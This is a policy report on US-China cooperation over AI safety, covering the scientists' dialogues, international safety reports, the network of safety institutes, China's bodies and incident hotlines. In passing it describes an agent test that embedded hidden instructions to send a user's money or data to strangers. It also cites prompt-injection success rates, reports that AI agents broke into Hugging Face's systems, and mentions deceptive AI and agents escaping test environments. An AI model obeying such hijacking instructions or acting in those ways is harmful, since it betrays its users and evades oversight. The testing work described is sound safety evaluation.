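The published lists of signers suggest that the dialogues have a small core of regulars but that the group around it changes, so the complaint that the same few people agree with each other every year is only partly right. The first four statements have 58 signers between them, about half of whom signed only once. Six people, including two organisers, signed all four, and Zhang Ya-Qin probably did too (the organisers' lists differ on whether he signed in Venice). About a third of the signers in Shanghai were new.

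The absences seem more serious. Nobody on those four lists worked for OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot at the time. Anthropic and the Chinese start-up StepFun had one signer each. A statement about what developers must do would carry more weight if more developers had helped write it. The organisers could reply that they want independent scientists, which is presumably also why they refuse the companies' money. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who signed in Beijing, was struck by how much the participants agreed. A sceptic would answer that the organisers had invited people who already shared the same worries.

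The Chinese participants may not be able to speak freely. A professor at Tsinghua takes a risk by criticising Beijing in front of foreigners, and officials attended part of the Beijing meeting. The Financial Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, took their presence as tacit endorsement. If so, the Chinese signatures may show what the government was willing to tolerate more than what the scientists privately believed.

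Still, the Chinese signers have gone well beyond their government's positions. In Beijing, they supported international audits of national rules, including China's. In London, Yao and Zhang signed a statement that recommends delaying the release of some open-weight models. Three months later, Xi endorsed "open source and openness". If the signatures show official tolerance, they could help American diplomats judge which proposals Beijing might accept. The American signers can say what they like, but none of them speaks for the Trump administration.

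CISS makes a more modest case for its own dialogue in the introduction to the podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), suggesting that keeping a channel open may be a way to manage risk. This is plausible, since an official in a crisis would rather call someone whose colleagues have already worked through a similar case. The claim is also almost impossible to disprove, because any year without a crisis would count as a success.

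The hardest objection to answer is that the statements impose no duties. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed the red lines in March 2024, but more than two years later his company had still not published a safety framework. Zhipu did delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, much as the London signers had recommended for models with strong hacking abilities, but it attributed the delay to its own test results.

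The red line on cyberattacks has worked no better. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network without human help. Nobody has defined "serious financial losses", and no institution has the job of deciding whether either model was able to cause them. The scientists in London had asked for a legal compact in April, which suggests that they too had lost some faith in statements.

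## What do Chinese scientists contribute to international safety reports?

Several of the scientists who signed the IDAIS statements also help produce reports that review the evidence on AI risks for governments. Chinese scientists advise on the best known of these, the International AI Safety Report, but write very little of it. They have much more say over a newer series from the World Internet Conference, an organisation in Beijing. Two Chinese experts also sit on a scientific panel that the United Nations appointed in February 2026.

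### How the International AI Safety Report comes together

The report began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where 30 countries and representatives of the European Union and the UN agreed to support a review of the science. Yoshua Bengio, who has chaired the report from the start, names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as its inspiration in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The team added two shorter updates in late 2025 because a yearly report could no longer keep up, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

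More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists commented on early drafts. Three groups then reviewed the combined draft: an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations, senior advisers who are prominent researchers, and companies and civil society organisations. The writers decided which comments to accept, and Bengio had the final say. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, ran the process.

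Governments have less power over the International AI Safety Report than over the IPCC's summary for policymakers, which they approve line by line. Neither Beijing nor Washington can remove a sentence it dislikes from the safety report. But the report is also easier for governments to disown later, because they have not approved every line.

Writing the report doesn't require access to a model, because the writers rely on what others have published. The 2026 edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references, and covers evidence up to December 2025. To explain how easily fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards, for example, the writers could compare published experiments, note where the results conflict, and send the draft to an adviser in Beijing, who can read the same papers. Both countries' export rules make exceptions for public research.

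### The Chinese contributors

The table includes everyone whom the two full editions list at a Chinese organisation, including one in Hong Kong.

| Role | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition | Power over the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government nominee | Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi | Comments on the draft |
| Senior advisers | Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, Tsinghua University | Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, Tsinghua University | Comment on the draft |
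| Writers | Kwan Yee Ng, Concordia AI; Leila Khalatbari, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Kwan Yee Ng, Concordia AI | Draft the text and respond to comments |
| Company reviewers | Zhipu (now Z.ai) | None | Comment on the draft |

As the Chinese government's nominee, Zeng can correct an error, suggest a paper or object to a claim. The members of his panel "provided technical feedback only", according to both Bengio and colleagues and the November 2025 update. Under the procedures published by the UK government (2024), the experts should work towards consensus, but if Zeng and the writers can't agree, the report can note his dissent.

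The UK government's page on the *International AI Safety Report* panel says that nominees will also share and promote the findings in their own countries. The state newspaper China Daily covered the 2026 edition in English, so its article is weak evidence that Chinese officials read the report.

Yao and Zhang were two of the 32 senior advisers in 2025 and two of the 24 in 2026. The writers have the most direct influence, but few of them work in China. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists Ng and Khalatbari among the 28 members of its writing group. A year later, Ng was the only one of 33 writers at a Chinese organisation, while nine worked at American universities. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), which came out between the two editions, lists 13 writers, none of them at a Chinese organisation, although Yao and Zhang advised on it.

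The lists don't show who wrote which passage, so outsiders can't measure what Ng added. She may well have brought in material that the others would have missed, since Concordia AI specialises in explaining Chinese AI policy to foreigners. The same people also work on related projects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) lists Ng as a writing coordinator and Yao and Zhang as steering committee members. Agreement between these documents is therefore weaker evidence of what Chinese scientists in general think than it would be if different people had written them.

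Zhipu reviewed the first edition, which came out in the same month that the Commerce Department added the company to the Entity List, though nothing suggests a connection. The 18 company reviewers in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none was Chinese. The lists don't show whether Chinese companies declined or were not asked. Their absence matters because a developer can catch mistakes about its own model. Someone at Moonshot, for instance, would know whether a published test of Kimi had used the settings the company recommends.

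### Chinese models and Chinese evidence

Chinese models are prominent in the 2026 edition. One table lists 12 language systems as examples of general-purpose AI, of which five are Chinese (GLM-4.5, Hunyuan-Large, Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2) and only three are American. Across all types of system in the table, including image generators and AI agents, at least eight of 38 are Chinese. The writers chose these examples, so the counts show that they paid attention to Chinese models, but not what share of the evidence concerns those models.

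The evidence on safeguards comes much more heavily from American companies. The *Second Key Update* includes a chart of how often attackers succeed with prompt injection, which means giving a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. Given ten attempts, attackers succeed about half the time. The figures come from developers. The chart names five of them (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and groups the rest under "Other". The update also names three companies that added protections against biological misuse, and these are also American.

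Readers of these reports therefore learn a lot about what Chinese models can do but little about how their developers protect them. Adding more Chinese advisers would do little to change this, because the writers have little Chinese material to review when safety frameworks are missing and CAICT's results are mostly anonymous.

No one seems to have published a count of how many of the 1,451 references come from Chinese institutions. A count would have to be based on authors' employers rather than their names, because many researchers with Chinese names work in the United States and Europe.

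### The American withdrawal

Saif Khan of the Commerce Department was the United States' nominee for the 2025 edition. In July 2025 the British government still listed a US nominee, Commerce Department lawyer Abby Warren. The 2026 edition has nominees from 29 countries, the same ones as before except the United States.

Bengio confirmed that the Americans had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department gave no explanation, so it is unclear whether officials objected to something in the text or were withdrawing from international agreements generally. The administration's wider policy suggests the second. Its AI Action Plan opposed letting international bodies create AI governance frameworks, and the White House worries that China and Russia could shape global standards, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating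 on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). But the report sets no standards and recommends no policies, so these objections don't obviously apply to it.

The US withdrawal did not weaken the science, because American academics still wrote much of the text and American companies still reviewed it. The United States now has several company reviewers but no government nominee, while China has a government nominee but no company reviewers.

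The 2026 edition is less useful in diplomacy than the January 2025 edition, because a Chinese official who quotes it to an American counterpart can't say that Washington helped to review it and backed the result. The January 2025 edition is the latest with nominees from both governments, but its evidence stops in December 2024. Even that backing was limited, because each edition carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

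### The World Internet Conference report

The World Internet Conference grew out of an annual event that China's internet regulator helped to organise in Wuzhen. Zeng, who now works at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge lead its AI safety programme. They led the conference's reports *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The second report came out in November 2026 as part of a planned annual series.

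People from nearly 60 organisations, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, contributed to the 2026 report. Chinese companies are far better represented than in Bengio's report, though DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are missing. Foreign contributors came from British and German universities, the African alliance Smart Africa and Sri Lanka's computer emergency team, among others. No American AI developer or university took part, although the Cloud Security Alliance, an American industry association, did.

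All 11 members of the writing group work at Chinese institutions or for the conference. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a co-leader but not one of the writers. The foreigners can comment on a text that other people draft, much as Yao and Zhang can with Bengio's report.

Despite this, the two groups judge the risk of losing control of AI in similar ways. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant abilities. Zeng's group counts loss of control among the "catastrophic and existential risks", whose triggers it considers poorly understood, and ranks crime, false information and failures of critical systems as more pressing. For irreversible harms, it wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before release, set thresholds in advance and keep a way to shut the system down. The agreement is less surprising because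 Zeng's group takes its figures on model abilities partly from Stanford University and Epoch AI, an American research organisation, and Bengio's team includes people from both.

The most original part of the Chinese-led report is an assessment of how ready 24 countries are to manage the risks of advanced AI. The assessment uses public information up to the end of August 2026 and scores it on 22 indicators, grouped under six headings. Most countries did fairly well on having institutions in place but worse on technical testing, compliance checks and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven of the 24, had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

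The assessment warns readers not to treat it as a ranking. Its results also call for caution because it looked for arrangements that outsiders can verify from public documents. A country could therefore do well by announcing a reporting scheme that nobody uses, or do badly because its effective scheme is confidential.

The World Internet Conference makes five proposals for joint action:

- Coordinate safety evaluations, so that different testers produce results that others can compare and review.
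- Coordinate verification, so that outsiders can check whether developers keep their safety commitments.
- Report incidents and respond to them jointly, so that a failure on one platform helps to protect others.
- Improve oversight of AI agents and open-weight models, so that people can trace who is responsible when something goes wrong.
- Share testing tools, methods and case studies with countries that have fewer resources.

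The proposals on evaluation and incidents fit the parallel testing described earlier, since institutes could carry them out by exchanging methods and findings. CAICT, which had six contributors, had already begun to recruit partners. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July CAICT launched an initiative in Geneva inviting organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and testing resources. But the conference's proposals are not binding, and the writers say their text does not represent any country's position.

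Their definition of an incident also needs work. It covers events that directly or indirectly cause harm such as injury, property damage or disruption of infrastructure. An AI agent that broke out of a test environment but did no damage would probably count only as a near miss, even though another government would want to hear about it.

The writers leave out military uses, which they accept are important, because their research concerns civilian settings. This probably makes it easier for companies and foreign universities to contribute. But the report therefore doesn't cover AI in nuclear command or weapons that malfunction in a crisis, so neither government can use it to prepare for the mistaken attack that worries Xiao Qian. Some of the danger she describes could still begin with a civilian system, such as a company's agent that accidentally gets into a foreign power grid.

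### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, along with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 members to the panel for three years by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Newsday reported that China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

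The American representative called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle a technology that will shape economic and strategic competition. China's representative wanted the panel to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and govern AI) as a core issue.

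The American complaint about regulation applies more to the dialogue, where governments negotiate, than to the panel, which only reviews research. Concern that governments influence the panel is more reasonable. Ukraine, for example, abstained partly because the panel's Russian member is a manager at a large state-owned bank.

The Chinese members are Song Haitao, an AI expert who works on policy and industry, and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs Zhejiang Lab. The Americans are Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado Boulder. All 40 members serve in a personal capacity, so the US vote did not stop Kumar and Palmer from joining. American institutions are also better represented than the number of American members suggests. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists six people from other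 countries with posts at American universities, but links only Wang to Chinese organisations.

Bengio co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, with the central warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety, so a smaller share of it is about severe risks than in the International AI Safety Report. The report also shows how concentrated the technology is. According to figures cited by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent. Nationals of the two countries hold 10 per cent of the panel's seats.

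The report got a friendly reception in China. Researchers at Fudan University described it as independent, scientific and non-politicised. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI is growing and that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm. The United States also took part in the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, where a White House science adviser spoke mostly about economic growth and AI adoption. The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

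### What a shared text can do

Reports like these give officials common terms. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. That would already rule out a drone that loses its radio link for a minute, one of the confusions that the Tsinghua and Brookings group has been trying to remove. Tanner and colleagues also describe a July meeting of policy experts who saw different international forums converging on the same risks, partly because of Bengio's two reports. (It would be strange if two reports with the same chair had very different lists.)

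A shared text also saves negotiators from arguing about basic facts. If an American envoy wants to discuss biological misuse, a report that Zeng, Yao and Zhang reviewed is a better starting point than an assessment by CAISI, which Beijing can dismiss as a rival's work. But advisers don't necessarily agree with every sentence of the report, and the US government declined to back the latest edition.

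The reports are possible because they rely on public evidence, but this also means they lag behind AI development. The UN panel estimates that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. That is a three- to eightfold increase in a year, so a figure that was right when the writers finished the 2026 edition would be far too low by the next edition. The writers also cannot assess unreleased models.

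Political caution also limits what the reports say. Bengio convened dialogues that called for red lines, but neither of the reports he leads makes policy recommendations. He and Ressa deliberately withheld advice because they thought it would politicise the UN panel's evidence. Yao and Zhang advised on a 2026 edition that weighs the benefits and dangers of open-weight models without recommending anything. Two months later in London, they signed a shorter statement calling for some releases to be delayed, which shows more clearly than the report what they think governments should do.

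Unequal participation would be the easiest of these problems to reduce. Bengio could ask for reviews of the next edition of his report from Alibaba, MiniMax and Tencent, which already contribute to the World Internet Conference report. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh could add foreign scientists to their writing group. Ó hÉigeartaigh commented informally on Bengio's 2026 edition and Zeng sat on its advisory panel, so the people who would arrange this already know one another.

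## Why is China outside the network of AI safety institutes?

Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of state-backed institutes that test AI models together, but China does not. When the network formed in 2024, China had no national institute that could join. It has had a body that claims that role since February 2025, so its absence today is mainly due to American policy and Beijing's preference for the United Nations.

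### The network

The US Commerce and State Departments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the American institute took the first chair. The members announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content and a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch. (NIST is the American standards agency that houses the US institute.)

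The International Network of AI Safety Institutes promised in its mission statement to "help drive technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance". This means testing models in compatible ways, so that a tester in London can interpret a result from Tokyo.

The British and American institutes and the network itself have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. The American institute became CAISI in June 2025, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. Britain became its coordinator, and the ten members stayed the same, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Like China, India was not a member, although it had announced an institute in January 2025.

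### Three joint tests

The members have published three joint tests, all mainly intended to improve their methods. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, questions about a given text, and tasks in 14 languages. Their experts met weekly and recorded the choices each team made. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* acknowledges that some of the benchmarks were probably too easy for current models, but this mattered little because the teams wanted to learn how to test together.

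The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. Human reviewers could interpret the same answer differently, even within one language and with detailed guides. Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* concludes that testers should set the grading criteria in advance and run their tests on common infrastructure.

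The third exercise dealt with AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks for the Singaporean part, half on fraud and half on leaks. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as help in finding a fake passport. Others paired a harmless request with a hijacking attempt, such as a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. A third group was vague or risky in a way the user hadn't noticed, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

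An agent could not pass by refusing everything, because refusing a harmless task counted as a failure. Its tools were simulated, so it could not do any real damage.

Singapore ran the tests on two models, one closed and one open-weight, using software called Moonshot (no relation to the Chinese developer). Two other models judged the results, and people from the participating countries checked their judgments. The testers measured how often a person and a judging model disagreed about whether the agent had passed a task. The tests ran in English and eight other languages, including Mandarin. The testers found the agents' tools, which are pieces of code, harder to translate than the tasks. Seah and colleagues treat lessons like this, rather than the models' scores, as the main result of the exercise.

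Since the members publish their methods, a laboratory in Shanghai can copy most of this design. But it had no part in deciding what counts as a safe answer in Mandarin. It also can't tell which models the members tested, because the published report labels them only A, B, C and D.

Membership does not guarantee much influence, though. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined each institute's role in the three exercises and found that those leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise and graded answers in Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model. Adan and colleagues see this as a weakness, because an institute that contributes tasks without controlling the tests can't evaluate models on its own terms.

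The Kenyan role is also attractive for China because a Chinese institute could write tasks and grade answers in Mandarin without access to an American model.

### Who could speak for China

ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* recounts that Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two Chinese organisers of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, publicly called in July 2024 for a Chinese institute that could join the network, which had not yet launched. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's institute.

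The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of Chinese institutions, debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Its members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, described it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes and said it had government support. DigiChina found no clear sign that it was a formal government office.

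*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of the association. In June 2025 the association appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. It did not test models itself. Its website was only in English, and its phone number and address were at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues conclude that its main job was to represent China abroad. They also think that making it a coalition let the government avoid choosing among rival institutions.

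Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* gives a less favorable account, calling the association a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. It suggests that Beijing may not have decided what it wanted.

Individual institutions carry out AI testing in China. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* identifies CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory as the closest counterparts to the American and British institutes in evaluation work, and TC260 as covering standards. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng Yi directs, serves as a kind of safety institute for the city.

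*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes how these bodies had developed by July 2026, when they met foreign experts at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Paul Triolo argues that foreigners had been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. He sees a division of labour in which Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the testing tools, while Zeng's institute and Tsinghua work on which risks the tests should cover. The laboratory's tools include OpenCompass, which runs hundreds of benchmarks on open and closed models. Zeng's group has its own benchmark, ForesightSafety Bench, which covers catastrophic risks and agents that act on their own.

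Shanghai AI Laboratory would be the obvious partner for a joint test, but it also trains its own models, so it would be evaluating its competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to models from Alibaba or DeepSeek before their release. CAISI also relies on developers' consent, but Tanner and colleagues note that it has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A foreign institute that worked with the laboratory could not assume that its partner knew anything about unreleased Chinese models.

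Alvin Graylin, who attended the same conference, is more sceptical than Triolo about how far Chinese thinking has changed. His contacts close to the regulators still used "safety" to mean mainly security and control of information, and he found that developers generally treated it as a compliance matter. He expects proposals on hacking and on biological and chemical misuse to get further in China than those on loss of control.

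### Why China is absent

China had no counterpart institute when the network launched, but that explains little of its absence since, as CnAISDA appeared only three months later. CnAISDA divides its work among existing organisations, which is unusual but should not rule out membership, because Canada and France did the same and both are members. A bigger problem is that nobody outside China knows how far the association can commit its own members, let alone the government.

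A second explanation is that the United States built the network with friendly countries. Most of the ten members are American allies, which fits this explanation but does not show why the organisers left other countries out. Britain had invited China to the Bletchley summit a year earlier, despite considerable controversy at home, so at least one founding member had seen value in having China take part.

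Security concerns are better documented. Singer and colleagues report that American policymakers were wary of technical cooperation because it might improve Chinese capabilities that also have military uses. They cite proposed legislation to restrict joint AI research, and note that BAAI is on the Entity List, which could make it harder to deal with CnAISDA's members. This concern is more serious for some tests than for others. The first exercise used an open-weight model and public benchmarks, from which China could have learned little of military value. The hacking tests in the third exercise would have been harder to share.

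The Trump administration took office in January 2025 stressing the opportunities of AI over its dangers, and the US institute's founding director soon resigned. The administration also largely dismantled the foreign aid agency that was to provide $3.8 million of the money the United States had promised the network. CAISI has published tests of Chinese models, which makes it an awkward host for Chinese testers. All of this makes an American invitation unlikely now, but it came too late to explain why China was missing in 2024.

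The United States has also become less active in the network. It is missing from the published lists of participants for the second and third joint tests, so the other members have been developing their methods without either of the two leading AI powers.

China's own preferences also help explain its absence. At a UN event in Geneva in July 2026, the Chinese diplomat Shen Jian backed AI governance within the UN so that all countries could take part equally, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026). The network of safety institutes, a group of ten members that Washington brought together, does not fit that principle well. CnAISDA's launch document combines the two approaches, with the UN as the central forum and the world's safety institutes sharing what they learn. That leaves room for China to join the network, but doing so doesn't seem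 to be a priority for Beijing.

### Membership, observer status or a technical link

China could take part in the network's work in three ways, which differ mainly in how much the members would have to show it.

| Arrangement | What the two sides could share | What they would hold back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full membership | Plans for future tests, draft results, some unpublished questions | Weights, and probably most work on hacking and biology |
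| Observer status | Draft methods, grading guides, lessons from finished tests | Unpublished questions and results |
| A link between one member and one Chinese institution | Translated tasks, grades and full records for an open-weight model | Anything about closed models |

The argument for making China a full member is that its models are widely used. Kenya's institute has as much reason to ask about Kimi or DeepSeek as about Claude, and a Chinese member could explain how developers set up their models and what the safeguards do. Chinese testers would also help write testing methods, which Chinese developers might then accept.

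If China joined, the other members would probably stop discussing sensitive results in the network and move that work to a smaller group, so the network would lose its most useful part. The members might also disagree about what to test, since Beijing counts politically unwelcome answers as a safety problem and most of the others do not.

Giving China observer status would be a smaller commitment for the members than full membership, and they could withdraw it if it went badly. It would let Chinese testers object to a method before everyone adopted it. However, much of what an observer would see ends up in public reports, and Beijing might dislike having a lower status than Kenya, which is a full member. If the seat went to CnAISDA, it might also send diplomats and professors to discussions that require the engineers who run the tests.

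A technical link is the most likely to happen because only two institutions have to agree. Singapore has already worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and Britain's institute has approached Chinese organisations, according to Singer and colleagues. Singapore and Shanghai AI Laboratory could repeat the fraud and leakage tests on an open-weight model, each grade the Mandarin answers, and examine where their grades differ. This would be a small version of the parallel testing described earlier, without closed models.

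Such a link would do little directly to build trust between Washington and Beijing. American officials would learn the results second-hand, and might press Singapore to stop if the work moved on to hacking. But the test would leave a record of whether a Chinese laboratory kept to an agreed method, which would help anyone deciding later whether to admit China to the network.

### The UN Global Dialogue

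The US and China both took part in the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue was open to all 193 UN member states, along with companies, scientists and campaigners, and the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. The sessions covered the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight.

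More than 1,500 written submissions arrived beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' priority suits China, which has made capacity-building its main theme at the UN. The United States attended only at a working level.

The dialogue is too large and too general to replace the network of AI safety institutes. Some policy experts at a later Brookings discussion found it abstract, though others saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence the rules. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session.

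### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also created its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam followed on 31 July, as China's Foreign Ministry reported in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

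By 9 November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China's legislature had decided to ratify the founding agreement, ahead of the other members. The agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but in practice China puts development first. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building in the Global South, according to the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* (2026). At the Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping also promised 5,000 places over five years on AI training courses for people from developing countries, but neither promise involves testing models.

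No major Western democracy signed the agreement in July. The United States objects to international bodies writing rules for AI. It has instead been building Pax Silica, a coalition the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, rare earths and other materials for AI. Pax Silica had 24 signatories after a summit in Washington in June 2026, where the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI growth.

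Graylin sets out two ways to see WAICO. It could be a rival institution, designed to set standards and make poorer countries dependent on China before the UN can agree on anything. Or it could complement the UN, whose secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and wants a global fund for similar training and computing power. Graylin thinks China intends WAICO as a rival, but that it will complement the UN in practice. He recommends that Western countries take part as observers and help with any technical work on evaluation. Critics could reply that Western participation would lend authority to standards largely written by China.

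### Whether two sets of institutions are forming

The network of AI safety institutes has no Chinese member, and WAICO began without a major Western democracy. But the network tests models, while WAICO mostly offers training and infrastructure, so a country could belong to both.

Kazakhstan already has ties to both camps. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and three weeks later President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership in setting up WAICO during a visit to Shanghai. Governments that want both American chips and Chinese training have good reason to do the same.

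The division would matter more for safety if WAICO began writing its own standards for testing models. A ministry in Astana choosing between Kimi and Claude might then have two safety scores it could not compare, each from a body the other side distrusted. Without prompting, several people Graylin met in Shanghai suggested avoiding this with an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency and perhaps linked to the UN.

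## What have the two governments agreed, and how would an incident warning work?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. By early December neither government had said publicly what would count as an incident or who would answer the line. Older hotlines and accident treaties give a fairly good idea of what the line would need.

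### Geneva and Lima

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round.

American officials came to discuss the risks of AI and had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over export controls. The Chinese delegation protested against those controls anyway, and the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI.

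Joe Biden and Xi Jinping got further than their envoys when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made similar promises in 2022, so only China's commitment was new.

The Lima statement covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon but not the software that warns of an incoming attack, although a false alarm could lead a human to make the wrong decision. The United States had gone further in 2022, when it promised to keep a human involved in every action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision. Biden left office two months after Lima, and the official talks on AI lapsed.

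### How the talks restarted

Donald Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026, agreeing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CISS. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they did not formalise it at the time. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that he doubted there would be any discussions if China were ahead in AI. He wanted to write American best practices and values into the guardrails and then "roll those out to the world", Lawder reported.

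In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials hoped to meet before Xi's visit to Washington. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. China called the charge groundless, and the talks still went ahead.

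Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which Beijing has long wanted to renegotiate. The two sides were also negotiating tariffs, so China still had something to gain from the meeting.

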